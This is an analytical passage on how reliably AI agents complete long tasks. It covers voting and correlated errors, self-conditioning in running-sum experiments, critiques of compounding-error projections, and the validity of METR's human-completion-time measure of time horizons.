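Step-level voting works only if a developer can separate the steps, a program can compare the answers, and errors are independent between votes. The puzzle meets the first two conditions by design, and its errors were close enough to independent, but open-ended work often meets none of the three.

In the Towers of Hanoi, the current position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs. *LEAD*, a 2026 paper that uses one-move-per-call prompting as a baseline, explains that discarding the history prevents errors from accumulating through it. The paper tests this on two puzzles, where the current state is enough to continue. A programmer halfway through redesigning a system depends on earlier decisions, abandoned attempts and guesses about what the client wants, which are difficult to fit into a short prompt. In such open-ended work, discarding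 the history would also remove the evidence that an earlier decision was wrong.

Voting is much less effective when each call handles more steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a call that handles 1,000 steps gets them all right only 0.004% of the time, so correct answers would almost never accumulate enough votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

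Completing a task also requires finding the right steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on the divisions. The agents solved every problem with two five-digit numbers. This is promising, but there are already well-known ways to divide multiplication problems. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so executing the individual steps perfectly would probably not have helped.

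Comparing answers is easy when each answer is a single move, but two correct programs can differ in every line. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples improved scores by only 2 percentage points on a coding benchmark and 0.5 points on a test of function calls, because votes split between different-looking answers. Running the programs against tests avoids this problem if someone has written tests for everything that matters, but nobody can write such a test for whether a business strategy is sound.

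Voting doesn't always help, even when answers are short and easy to compare. *DIANOIA* finds that voting lowered the score from 70.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems with numerical answers. The paper attributes the loss to problems that the model gets wrong more often than right. The difference is only four problems out of 30, so chance may explain part of it.

Independence is the hardest condition to verify. Copies of a model share their training and often their prompt. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists both among the reasons many agents converge on the same wrong answer. If an instruction is ambiguous, every copy may misread it the same way.

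Rare shared errors can cancel most of the benefit of voting. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters who usually err independently but occasionally enter a shared failure state. Suppose each voter normally errs 1% of the time, but on one step in a thousand they all become 90% likely to err. The majority is then wrong about once in a thousand steps, compared with about once in 80 million without the shared state. Testing the voters one at a time would barely reveal the problem, because each voter's overall error rate rises only from 1% to 1.09%.

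Adding voters doesn't remove this limit. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves, for a model in which a common factor influences every vote, that even an unlimited number of voters leaves some errors. If each voter is 99% accurate and the correlation between the tendencies behind their votes is 0.5, the majority's error rate can't fall below about 0.05%, so the 50% length can't exceed about 1,400 steps.

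Votes shared errors even in the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps, but the researchers found many more when they kept long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of the excess. One step still needed 18 votes. In their samples of the two competing wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end both times. They suggest making errors less alike by rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

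The same problem limits ordinary checking. If two checks each catch 90% of mistakes and their misses are independent, together they catch 99%. The agent with a 1% error rate would then have a 50% length of 6,931 steps. If the second check instead misses half of what the first misses, they catch only 95%, and the length falls to about 1,386 steps. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a second check fails on the mistakes that the first missed, and they expect a checker to help most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use.

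## Testing in experiments whether errors compound

The length formula assumes that an agent is as accurate on its last step as on its first. Success rates on ordinary long tasks can't test this, because long tasks usually have harder steps as well as more steps. If an agent completes 90% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks, it may have made mistakes at a constant rate, it may have become less accurate as it worked, or the five-hour tasks may have included something it could never do.

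An experiment can separate these possibilities by repeating one kind of step at several task lengths and scoring every step. The result also depends on the scoring method. Suppose an agent keeping a running total makes a mistake at step 5 and adds correctly from then on. A researcher who compares each total with the true one will mark every total from step 5 onward as wrong, while one who checks whether each total follows from the previous total will find a single error.

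### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The dictionary and the sequence of words supplied all the necessary knowledge and the plan, respectively, so any mistakes came from carrying out the plan, which the researchers call execution.

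They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model did the task 100 times and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1%, that would have taken 69 turns. A constant rate would have to be at least 4.5% to explain the result, but the error rate on individual turns rose as the runs went on. Models that did very well over the first 100 turns also became less accurate after that.

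Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they added supplied numbers to a running total, but it stayed well above their accuracy on the full task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

A small change to the step can greatly change how well a model performs. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on maintaining a counter that rose by one at each step. The models maintained the counter where they had failed to maintain the running sum. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running sum requires at every turn. An error rate measured on one kind of step may be a poor guide to another, even for the same model.

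Larger models lasted for more turns, and Sinha and colleagues report that the gains from size did not seem to diminish. The task requires no extra knowledge, so one of the usual explanations for why larger models do better, that they know more, doesn't apply. They tested at most four sizes per model family and chose not to fit a scaling law. The largest Qwen3 model was only eight times the size of the smallest, so the results can't show whether each tenfold increase in size multiplies the number of turns by more than the last.

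### Why accuracy falls during a run

A model might become less accurate because it has more text to process, or because that text contains its own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Wang and colleagues think this kind of design, unlike most studies of failed runs, can support causal claims.

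Both causes contributed. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer history reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They hypothesize that it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

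Increasing model size helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell as the number of errors in the history increased.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, did not self-condition. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers in the history was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may make models pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the history. Gemma3 models that only followed an instruction to reason step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in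 the history, still self-conditioned.

Sinha and colleagues write in one heading that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning, but in the abstract of their conference paper they claim only that it "mitigates" it. Later work supports the weaker claim. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested how 11 reasoning models performed after seeing failed attempts at problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. The models did worse, and their new solutions resembled the failed ones. Performance fell most in smaller open models, but it also fell somewhat in frontier models. Labelling the attempt as incorrect did not reliably help. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its answers got worse.

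These results may be compatible with those for Qwen3. The history in the running-sum task contained wrong totals but none of the reasoning behind them, whereas the models in *Contextual Drag* were given whole chains of faulty reasoning. Agents usually work in conditions closer to those in *Contextual Drag*, because their earlier plans and notes often remain in their context.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares each model's accuracy on the same problems with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation. The rank correlation between the two sets of accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. The researchers conclude that wrong answers can mislead even a model that was initially confident. But the correlations do not show how much accuracy fell, since a model whose accuracy fell equally on every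 problem would have a correlation of 1.

### What self-conditioning can and cannot explain

Self-conditioning can't affect when an agent makes its first mistake, because until then its history contains no mistakes of its own. Sinha and colleagues measure task length as the number of turns a model completes before its first mistake. The short lengths they report, such as fewer than 15 turns for Qwen3-32B, must therefore come from the model's ordinary error rate and the growing length of its history. Self-conditioning explains why accuracy keeps falling after the first mistake.

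Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes an agent more likely to make another, matters when a mistake does not end the task and the agent needs to notice and repair it. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent repeatedly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, because an agent that doesn't know how to do a task may also repeat itself.

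In the running-sum task, accuracy improved considerably when Sinha and colleagues removed older mistakes from the history by showing the model only its most recent turns. Asking the model to check its previous total worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the extra text filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

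Deleting the record of a mistake can be harmful when an agent acts on the world. If the agent has deleted the wrong file, the file is still missing after the record is gone. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from edited histories with no environment behind them, so correcting the record left nothing else to repair. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which agents were most likely to repeat a failed command after someone had deleted it from their history, and those agents were no more successful at the task.

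### Thousands of steps in one answer

The running-sum task can also measure how many steps a model completes in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. Models that reasoned first did far better:

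| Model | Steps in one answer at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column uses the length formula at 80% success to calculate the constant error rate that would produce each length. The experiment did not test whether the rate was constant. Sinha and colleagues scored only the final sum, and a model could have checked and corrected its work before answering. The measurements of these 2025 models are also rough, because cost limited the tests of frontier models to between 20 and 50 runs. Even so, GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models, whose implied accuracies are 99.99% and 99.81%.

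Another weakness of adding a list as a test of long tasks is that a model could, in theory, learn to add the numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplying small matrices, which researchers generally believe cannot be shortened in this way. Without written reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices, but reasoning again made much longer chains possible.

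### Does success fall faster than independence predicts?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks closer to ordinary work, in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long they estimated a person would need. Average success was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

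One paper concludes that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict. It treats the 30-minute to 2-hour tasks as having about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. If errors were independent, a model's success rate on the longer tasks should then equal its success rate on the shortest ones raised to the power of four. For Qwen3 30B, this calculation gives 33%, but the actual rate was 22%.

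But Qwen3 30B is an exception. Across all ten models, the same calculation predicts an average success rate of 46%, below the observed 51%. Eight models did better than predicted, including Mistral 24B, which succeeded 63% of the time against a prediction of 30%. A ninth, GLM-4.5 Air, fell short by only 2 points, well within the margin of error. The claim fits the results better on the 5-to-30-minute tasks, which are treated as twice as long as the shortest. Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on those tasks.

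Whether success fell as independent errors would predict depends on the assumed number of steps. The middle of the 30-minute to 2-hour range is 75 minutes, 30 times the middle of the shortest range. If steps increased in proportion to human time and errors were independent, DeepSeek V3's 93% success on the shortest tasks would predict only 11% on the longer ones. It achieved 85%, so success would have fallen much more slowly than independence predicts. But Khanal and colleagues found that human time was a poor guide to steps. Document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

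Their explanation for a faster decline is also doubtful. They argue that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. If any mistake ends the task and the average error rate stays the same, this clustering raises the chance of success. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps, but all of them occur in the same 1% of runs. The other 99% succeed however long they are. Wang and colleagues correctly note that dependence between steps can push success above or below the formula's prediction. But staying wrong does reduce success when agents would otherwise have repaired their mistakes.

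As evidence that errors are correlated, Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of the shortest runs and 25% of the longest. That seems to be better evidence that the longest tasks were harder from the start. They also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which could have caused some of the failures on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* is therefore weak evidence about whether errors compound faster than they would if they were independent. It is more useful as evidence about which kinds of work become less reliable as tasks get longer. The partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software but barely changed for document processing.

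### A rising error rate, and projections that don't follow

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) came closer to a proper test by using artificial tasks with identical steps. Agents updated account balances, tracked a variable through a series of assignments, edited a string, or followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Mittal tested nine models on tasks of several lengths, in 10,664 runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

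For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success as tasks get longer. A constant error rate fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success remained high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The third shape, a straight-line decline, implies an error rate that rises gradually, but it represents only one of the patterns such a rise could follow, so a constant rate could fit best of the three without being correct.

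Mittal did find signs of a gradual rise in the error rate. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. These figures might exaggerate the rise if steps were marked wrong because of mistakes carried over from earlier steps. Under that kind of scoring, an agent that had a constant error rate of 2% per step and couldn't repair its mistakes would appear to fall from about 90% accuracy in the first ten steps of a 30-step run to about 60% in the last ten.

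The hidden-chain task avoids this problem, because success at one length can predict success at another. If the error rate is constant, doubling the length should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B followed 8 links 87% of the time, which predicts 76% for 16 links, but it managed only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 67% at 8 links, which predicts 45% at 16, but Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero and DeepSeek-V3 to 27%. All the scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs at each length. DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could easily be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the other two. On this task, at least, the strongest models became more error-prone as the chain got longer.

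Mittal also argues that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline. Success fell faster when agents saw only a shortened history. This result appears to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who improved accuracy by shortening the history. The results probably differ because the running-sum task requires only the latest total, while Mittal's agents may have lost information they still needed. If so, Mittal's experiment shows that shortening the history can do more harm than good, but not that a long history is harmless.

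The study's best-known numbers are its projections for ordinary benchmarks and for work in production. Mittal says they come from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and the formula for a constant error rate. They don't:

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to the power of the steps | Reliability per step needed for the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 0.90 |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 0.93 |
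| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 30% | 0.00004% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 24% | effectively zero | 0.99 |

No single error rate produces these projections. Mittal may have made a separate projection for each pair of model and task and then averaged them. At 100 steps, nearly all the remaining success would come from pairs with almost perfect reliability, so the average would fall slowly. That calculation would be reasonable, but the average would mix very different agents, so a manager could not use it to predict what one agent will do. An agent with a measured reliability of 0.61 should fail more often than not on a task of only two steps.

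### What happens to the length formula

Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They cite one study in which coding agents showed signs of strain before they failed, and another in which failures clustered at a particular stage of the work. They also cite Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model lost track of the business in some runs and rarely recovered. These collapses didn't clearly coincide with a full context window. No general theory explains all these patterns, and some of them conflict.

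This verdict seems right. The formula's main prediction is that halving the error rate doubles task length. The formula gives a baseline for measuring departures, and different departures change that prediction in different ways.

If success drops sharply beyond a certain task length, as in eight of Mittal's 36 combinations, making fewer mistakes before that point barely lengthens the tasks an agent can complete, so the developer has to find out what causes the drop.

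Occasional collapses matter mainly when a task requires high reliability. Suppose an agent collapses in 20% of runs, whatever their length, and otherwise errs on 1% of steps. The length of task it completes half the time is 47 steps, instead of 69 without the collapses, and halving the per-step error rate still doubles that length. But its success rate can't exceed 80%, however low the per-step error rate falls. A client who needs 90% couldn't use the agent for tasks of any length until the developer made collapses rarer.

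Self-conditioning leaves the formula unchanged if any mistake ends the task. If agents can repair mistakes, it can greatly reduce the length of the tasks they can complete. For example, if an agent's earlier mistakes reduced the share of mistakes it repairs from 90% to 50%, it could complete tasks only a fifth as long. Halving the error rate could then more than double task length, because an agent with fewer earlier mistakes would also be more likely to repair new ones.

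If the error rate rises during a task, reducing it lengthens the tasks an agent can complete by less than the formula predicts. When the chance of a mistake grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, halving it at every step multiplies task length by only 1.4, and cutting it tenfold multiplies length by 3.2. Equal proportional reductions in errors would still multiply task length by a constant factor.

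A developer can also stop the error rate from rising during a task, which can suddenly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent whose error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step has a 50% length of about 36 steps. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, the length would be 693 steps, 19 times as long, although accuracy on the first step would be the same. Larger models made some progress of this kind in the running-sum task, where they coped better with a long but correct history. While such progress lasts, task length can grow faster than first-step accuracy would suggest, and returns to compute may appear to accelerate. Once the rate stops rising, this source of growth ends unless agents begin to improve with practice, as people usually do.

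## Using human completion time to stand for the number of steps

Most real work has no agreed number of steps, so evaluators measure a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. This time can stand in for the number of steps only if the two are proportional.

If a person spends τ minutes on each step, a task that takes *t* minutes has this many steps:

*n* = *t* / τ

Substituting this into the length formula gives the length, in human minutes, of the tasks an agent completes with success rate *s*:

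*t* ≈ τ × (−ln *s*) / ε

If τ is 2 minutes and the error rate is 1%, the 50% length is 69 steps, or about 2 hours 20 minutes. Measuring growth doesn't require knowing τ. As long as τ stays the same, halving the error rate doubles the length in minutes as well as in steps.

### When the minutes per step vary

τ probably differs between fields. If each tool call is one step, the calls that Khanal and colleagues counted imply that a step takes a person about 9 minutes in document work and under 3 minutes in software. An agent that errs on 1% of calls in both fields would have a 50% horizon of about 10 hours for documents and 3 hours for software, although it is equally reliable in both.

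In some fields, human completion time may be a poor guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

τ may also change with task length. Long projects can include more waiting for programs to run and more thinking between actions, so a task that takes ten times as long might have only five times as many steps. The number of steps would then grow as *t*^0.7, which produces the same success curve as a hazard rate that falls during the task, with κ at 0.7. Steps that get longer in longer tasks are therefore another possible explanation for the wide gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons.

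### How METR times its tasks

METR built its original set of 170 tasks from three collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff, timed with a web app |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Contractors for 76 tasks, estimates for 21 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Fixed in advance |

SWAA tasks are single decisions or short completions, such as choosing a file or filling in a word of code. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench contains open-ended research engineering problems, and people had eight hours to score as high as they could on each. METR set the pass mark for AI agents at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours are therefore a time limit METR chose rather than a measured completion time.

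The contractors had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

METR rates each task by the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5. The geometric mean suits times that vary by ratios, and METR found that it predicted AI performance better. It also limits the influence of one very slow tester, which matters because, according to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically has only about four attempts.

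When METR has no usable successful attempts at a task, it estimates the human completion time from test runs by its own staff and from similar tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 rely on these expert estimates. The proportion is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had measured times for only 5 of 31.

These estimates can be far off. Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR, recalls hearing that only 60% of the estimates for some tasks fell within a factor of three of the measured average. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard one. METR's November 2026 update added tasks with far longer estimated times than the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot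 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models' horizons therefore probably depend more on estimates than older models' horizons do.

### How well human time predicts success

In METR's original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. The corresponding correlation, 0.91, was stronger than the average correlation between two models' results, 0.73. This comparison makes human time look somewhat more predictive than it is, because averaging over all the models removes noise that remains when comparing two. Human time is still a strong predictor for a measure that uses no information about AI.

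However, the tasks ranged from one second to about 30 hours, and success is easier to predict over such a wide range than among tasks of similar length. After METR accounted for task length, successes and failures still had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, so some tasks were harder for most models than their length suggested.

A strong correlation also doesn't show that longer tasks have proportionally more steps, since a task with one very hard part takes people a long time too. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares Claude Shannon's discovery of information theory, which took about five years, with Roald Amundsen's voyage through the Northwest Passage, which took about three. It would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. METR's method doesn't require completion time to measure the difficulty of everything people do, but the example is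 a good reason not to assume that a relationship found in short software tasks extends to discoveries that take years.

### Whose time counts

METR also asked contractors to fix issues in one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers, who knew the code, had fixed the same issues 5 to 18 times as fast. One issue took maintainers 5 minutes and contractors 81. Another took maintainers 20 minutes, while contractors spent 113 minutes on it without producing an acceptable fix. METR had times from both groups for only four issues, so the ratio is very uncertain, but the difference is large enough to matter.

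The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took maintainers less than 5 minutes, but one contractor needed 93 minutes and the models failed in all of their roughly 30 runs.

A likely reason is that contractors and AI agents both start without knowing the code and must spend steps learning it. The match isn't exact, because contractors sometimes had to look up tools that the models already knew, and the models had more trouble with the larger context of the code.

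If the same ratios applied elsewhere, an agent with a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. A manager deciding whether to give an agent work that her experienced staff now do needs the shorter figure, but the longer one is more relevant if she would otherwise hire an outsider. METR acknowledges that its testers probably take longer than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, because the testers have less context.

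### What failed attempts reveal

METR estimates how long a task takes from successful attempts only, which leaves out information from the failed ones. Suppose two testers finish a task in 2 hours and two others give up after 4. METR would rate the task at 2 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least 4 hours to finish, the geometric mean for all four testers is at least 2.8 hours.

A limit on working time creates a similar problem. METR paid its testers for up to eight hours per task. Suppose one task takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another from 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. If METR saw only attempts finished within eight hours, it would rate both tasks at about 4 hours.

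METR left failures out because some testers lacked the right expertise or stopped for unclear reasons, and because the payment scheme encouraged them to abandon a difficult task and start another. When METR calculated a time horizon for the testers the same way it does for AI models, it got only about 1.5 hours, which it considers artificially low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless uses the human failures to define another measure, the longest task at which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's testers. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It can grow so quickly because the testers' success rate falls as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in the model greatly increases the task length at which the two are equally reliable. If many testers failed because of how METR paid them, much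 of that speed is poor evidence of how fast AI is improving.

In a more cautious reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the use of estimates for tasks nobody had completed.

Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47% but barely changed the doubling time. Even if the increase were 28% for the oldest model and 47% for the newest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth between them. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

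A systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, that would move the date at which an agent reaches a given horizon by about eight months. The reanalysis is a blog post whose code was almost entirely written by AI, so its exact percentages deserve some caution, but the stability of the doubling time has a simple explanation.

### Errors that change the doubling time

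Suppose the best agent's true horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years. Errors in the human times could change the measured growth as follows:

| Error in the human times | First horizon | Last horizon | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4 | 6 months |
| Too long by a factor of 2 throughout | 2 hours | 32 hours | 4 | 6 months |
| Too long by a factor of 2 at 1 hour and 4 at 16 hours | 2 hours | 64 hours | 5 | 4.8 months |
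| Too long by a factor of 2 at 1 hour, correct at 16 hours | 2 hours | 16 hours | 3 | 8 months |

When we divide one horizon by the other, an error cancels out only if it multiplies both by the same factor, so an error that changes with task length still affects the ratio.

Such an error can exaggerate growth without creating a false acceleration. In the third row, the error doubles each time the true length grows sixteenfold. If that pattern continues, the measured horizon grows as the true horizon to the power of 1.25, and the line on METR's chart becomes steeper but stays straight. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the true horizon by 4, it multiplies the measured horizon by about 5.7. Returns to compute would appear to accelerate only if the error grew by a larger factor with each further sixteenfold increase in length.

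METR found a probable case of an error that varies with task length when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of issues from open-source software projects. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The time estimates for SWE-bench assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. They were too short compared with contractors' times, mainly for the easiest issues. METR thinks this understated weaker models' horizons and overstated the growth rate.

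METR's own times could contain errors in the other direction. In recordings of 50 attempts, METR found that testers often spent a quarter to three-quarters of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes short tasks look longer than the work they contain, so the growth from short to long tasks looks smaller than it is. If METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, their speed would make the long tasks look too short, which would also make the growth look smaller.

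Random errors in the human completion times probably exaggerate the growth in time horizons. They weaken the measured relationship between human time and success, which makes the fitted success curve too flat. For the strongest models, which solve most of the tasks, a flatter curve puts the 50% point at too long a task. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) suggests that correcting this could reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

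The effect on the doubling time would be smaller. METR's TH1.1 estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. Reducing only the later figure by 30% would remove half a doubling and lengthen the average doubling time by about 9%. A 60% reduction would lengthen it by about a quarter. We can't tell how much the opposing errors cancel, because METR has measured so few of the longest tasks.

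### Counting the agent's own work

The number of actions an agent takes to complete a task depends on the agent and its tools, which makes it a poor substitute for human time as a measure of task length. One agent might edit ten files with ten commands, while another writes a short program that edits them all. A struggling agent can also take more actions than a competent one, which would make the same task count as longer. METR attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 to repeating failed actions, compared with 2 of 32 by the later model o1.

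Tokens have the same problem. A model that reasons in writing may use 20,000 tokens on a task that another completes with 2,000, but the task is the same length for both. Token counts are useful for calculating what an agent costs, but they don't give a common measure of task length for models from different years. METR's unit avoids this problem because it refers to an amount of human labour, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the limits of its method.

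### Estimating difficulty from the results

Another approach is to estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it. Item-response theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to analyse exams, does this by estimating pupils' abilities and questions' difficulties together. A simple version for AI models is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, *a* reflects the model's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of *d*. This assumes that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

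Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

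This result is hard to reconcile with a constant number of minutes per step. If a 30-minute task had 15 times as many steps as a 2-minute task, an agent that completed 90% of the shorter tasks should complete only about 21% of the longer ones. Testers spent varying amounts of time reading instructions, which makes human time a less accurate measure of the work in short tasks and might explain part of the flat stretch.

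On all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, the flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's assumption did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Horizons in that range could lengthen quickly with little gain in ability, so rapid growth there would be weak evidence that AI progress had sped up.

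Despite this criticism, METR's chart is still a fairly good record of ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. They suggest that METR may have measured ability accurately but labelled it with somewhat inaccurate times. They also don't dispute the exponential trend, since their method doesn't use release dates.

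*BRIDGE* (2026) finds a linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time across several benchmarks, and estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. This may be compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's result, because a relationship can be close to linear overall and still have a flat stretch. *BRIDGE* also uses the relationship to infer human times for new benchmarks from AI results alone. This is cheaper than paying testers, but the inferred times can't be used to test whether human time predicts AI success, because the method assumes it does.

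Tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses another item-response model, in which human time only partly determines difficulty. Barry objects that the model's single quantity for the remaining variation combines real differences in difficulty with errors in the estimated times.

Repeated runs suggest that much of the variation is real. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if human time determined a model's chance of success, all of its runs on a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Models tended to succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks, and errors in the human times could explain only part of this.

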